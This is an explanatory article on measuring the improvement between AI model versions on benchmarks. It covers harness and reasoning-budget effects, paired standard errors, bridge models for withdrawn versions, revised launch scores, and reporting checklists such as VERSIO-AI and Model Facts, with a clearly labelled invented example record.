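The matched result in step 2 shows whether B is better with the same resources. The best-effort result in step 3 shows what a user can gain by switching if they set up each version well. Choosing the best of several settings exaggerates that second result, because the highest of six scores is partly due to luck. Testers can correct for this by running the chosen setting again and reporting the new score.

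The anchor shows how the new conditions affected A, but they may have affected B differently. If the old harness still works, the testers can run B with it too. Suppose B scores 72% with the old harness. Then the new conditions added 6 points to B's score but only 4 to A's, and B leads by 1 point with the old harness and 3 with the new one. The report should give both leads, because a single figure for "the improvement from A to B" would hide the difference.

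An anchor can't correct for training on material similar to the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions a check with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar material but don't prove it. A second test with unpublished questions helps to show whether an improvement extends beyond the first test.

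### Comparing the answers in pairs

The remaining 3 points could still be chance. If the test has 500 questions, the October results might look like this:

| | A correct | A wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B correct | 350 | 40 | 390 (78%) |
| B wrong | 25 | 85 | 110 |
| Total | 375 (75%) | 125 | 500 |

Only the 65 questions on which the versions disagree can show which is better. B won 40 of them and A won 25, so B's lead is 15 questions, or 3 points. The standard error of the lead is:

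standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of questions that only B solved, c the number that only A solved, and n the total. That gives √(40 + 25 − 225/500) / 500 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to just over 6 points. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that B is better, nor does it show that the versions are equal, since B could be 6 points ahead.

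If the testers had kept only the two totals, they would have had to treat the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, and the standard error would have been about 2.7 points. Pairing reduces it because many questions are easy for both versions or hard for both, and those questions no longer add noise.

If the versions disagreed at the same rate and B's true lead was 3 points, a test would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The questions must also be largely independent. If ten of them concern one long document, a version that misreads the document may fail all ten, and the formula will understate the error.

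Some of the 65 disagreements may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Running both versions several times and averaging the results for each question reduces this noise, but it can't correct for unrepresentative questions.

The 4 points from the changed conditions are also uncertain. If A correctly answered 35 questions in October that it had missed in March, and missed 15 that it had answered correctly, the standard error is 1.4 points and the 95% interval is about 1 to 7 points. The testers can calculate this range only if they kept A's individual answers from March.

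### How far do conditions move scores?

A change of harness can raise a score more than a new model can. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. For comparison, Astra scored 32 points more than Opus 5 with the Standard harness. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 METR research in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some agentic tasks.

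These effects are unusually large because ARC-AGI-3 rewards remembering what happened many moves earlier, which the two harnesses handle differently. A memory feature helps little on a test of short, separate questions. The reasoning budget can still affect scores on ordinary tests, as it did for Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

Random variation matters most on small tests. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which found that the ranking of the best models could change with the seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), the sampling settings, the prompt format or the hardware. The size of a test explains much of this. If a model has an even chance on each of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its score between runs is about 9 points. On 500 such problems, it is just over 2 points.

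Published scores can also change after release. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's result on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, doubled to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

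OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy see OpenAI's revised scores as "benchmaxxing", their word for repeating evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says many details still change in the last hours before a launch, and suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure. Some of the revisions favoured competitors, so they don't prove on their own that OpenAI was selecting results. A researcher who copies a score from a launch page should save the page and note the time.

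### When the old version is gone

If the provider has withdrawn version A, nobody can rerun it, and any correction depends on a substitute.

A third model tested under both sets of conditions can help estimate how much the change in conditions affects scores. Suppose model C scored 65% when tested with A in March and scores 68% in October. If the new conditions would raise A's score by the same 3 points, A would now score about 74%, and B's lead would be 4 points. This estimate is less certain because it also includes the error in C's change. If the standard error is 1.7 points for B's lead over A's March answers and 1.4 points for C's change, the combined standard error is √(1.7² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.2 points.

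That figure doesn't account for the possibility that the new conditions would have affected A and C differently. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score and 36 to Astra's at the same setting, although on different sets of games. Two or three bridge models are safer than one, because the changes in their scores show how much the effect varies between models. At least one should be an open-weight model, because no provider can withdraw it.

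Rescoring A's stored answers is more precise if only the scoring has changed. If the testers have since found wrong answer keys for 10 of the 500 questions, they can correct the keys and mark A's March answers again without making any new assumption about the model. This also works when a new scoring script ignores formatting that the old one rejected. It doesn't work when the prompt, tools or token limit has changed, because A might have answered differently. To rescore, the testers need A's full answers and, for a task with many steps, a record of every step.

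The third option is an index such as the ECI, which links models through their results on other tests. If A had enough benchmark results before its withdrawal, it still has a score on the same scale as B. But the index is too imprecise to resolve small differences. Under the ECI formula, a rise from 75% to 78% corresponds to about 0.8 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and 2.1 on one with WeirdML's, while the 90% interval for a recent leading model can be more than 6 points wide.

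### What to write down beside a score

Most of these corrections are possible only if the first testers kept good records. VERSIO-AI, the 13-item checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor, is based on the settings their audit looked for, such as reasoning modes, tools, supporting software, sampling temperature and prompt design. Three of its items form a core, which they estimate would take about two sentences in most papers:

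- Item 1 is the exact model version.
- Item 5 is the "capability frame", or what the result is supposed to be evidence about. It has to fit the model, so a test of a small, cheap model can't be presented as a test of the best AI available.
- Item 7 is whether the model used its reasoning mode, if it has one.

The other items apply where relevant. Item 12, for example, covers sampling settings and whether a repeat run would give the same answers. Gringras and Salahshoor have opened the checklist to comments and expect items 5 and 12 to change most.

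MI-CLEAR-LLM, an earlier checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in medicine, overlaps with items 1 and 12 of VERSIO-AI. Researchers who follow it report the model and query date, how they handled random variation, the exact prompts, and whether their test data were independent of the training data. It mainly covers procedure, whereas item 5 of VERSIO-AI also covers the conclusion. TRIPOD-LLM is much longer, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, it was designed for clinical prediction models and doesn't fit the most common kind of study, in which researchers test an existing model on a practical task.

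Iacono proposes a fuller list called Model Facts, which includes the access route, region, system prompt, handling of long contexts, number of repetitions, any model used as a judge, and cost. His framework also adds a note, written when a journal accepts the paper, listing models released since the tests. Compute class and the state of the benchmark complete the record. The table shows a completed record for version B. All the details of A, B and the test are invented, but the frontier models are real.

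| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | model-b-2026-08-20 and model-a-2026-01-15, through the developer's own API |
| Dates | B released 20 August 2026; both versions run 12 to 14 October; study published 20 November |
| Test | All 500 questions of test Y, second edition, answers unpublished |
| Harness | Testers' own software, version 3.1; code execution allowed, no web access; system prompt in the appendix |
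| Effort and budget | Reasoning "high"; at most 50,000 tokens per question; $640 for B and $590 for A |
| Sampling | Default settings, one attempt per question, one run; the API offers no fixed seed |
| Refusals | B declined 6 questions and A declined 4, all counted as wrong; no fallback model |
| Matched result | B 78%, A 75%; lead of 3 points, standard error 1.6 |
| Best-effort result | B 82%, A 80%, both at "max" in a repeat run |
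| Earlier result | A scored 71% in March with version 2.4 of the harness |
| Compute class | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for B, labelled Speculative; based on press reports about chips |
| Distance from the frontier | ECI 158, against 166 for GPT-6 Astra in Epoch's September data; 8 points, or about seven months |
| Saturation | Not saturated: the five best models score 76% to 84%, and an audit puts the ceiling near 96% |
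| Changes since the tests | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra released in November; neither tested |

This record supports a conclusion like this: "In October 2026, model-b-2026-08-20 answered 78% of test Y correctly at high reasoning effort, with code execution and one attempt per question. Its 3-point lead over model-a-2026-01-15 under the same conditions was not statistically clear. Stronger models were available, so model-b's failures don't show the limits of AI systems at that time."

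A paper that reported only 71% and 78% could have claimed a 7-point improvement. The compute class adds little here, because the estimate is Speculative and the testers ran both versions directly. The compute class would be more useful to someone deciding which models the study covered.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

The best comparisons can be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry will be able to test the strongest models properly, while other academics use older models that they can access for free. They propose that research funders pay for API access.

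Iacono suggests a smaller check, which he calls a sentinel bridge. Before the study, researchers choose a small set of questions that could change its conclusion, such as borderline cases, difficult ones and dangerous failures. They later run only these on the successor. Even a random selection of 50 questions would have a standard error of about 5 points, assuming the same rate of disagreement as between A and B, so the check could detect only a large change. A deliberately difficult selection can't estimate the overall score. Nobody has tested whether such small sets predict the outcome of a full rerun.

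Providers also withhold details that a complete record needs. Iacono applied Model Facts to his own use of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT. He couldn't identify the exact system behind the product name or how ChatGPT had routed his requests, and he hadn't recorded token use or cost. Developers' own reports have gaps too. Reuel and Hardy found that Astra's system card omitted the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test. Marking a missing setting "not disclosed" is still useful, because later researchers then know they can't assume it was the same.

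The objection about compliance is harder to answer, because researchers can complete every item and still test a weak model with poor prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that VERSIO-AI covers only what authors choose to report. A reviewer who just counts completed items would miss a badly chosen harness. The core items are still worth the two sentences they take, since a reader who knows the version and reasoning mode can at least see that the test was weak. It is unknown whether checklists also lead researchers to choose better models. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but note that a smaller gap by then would not by itself show that the checklist caused it.
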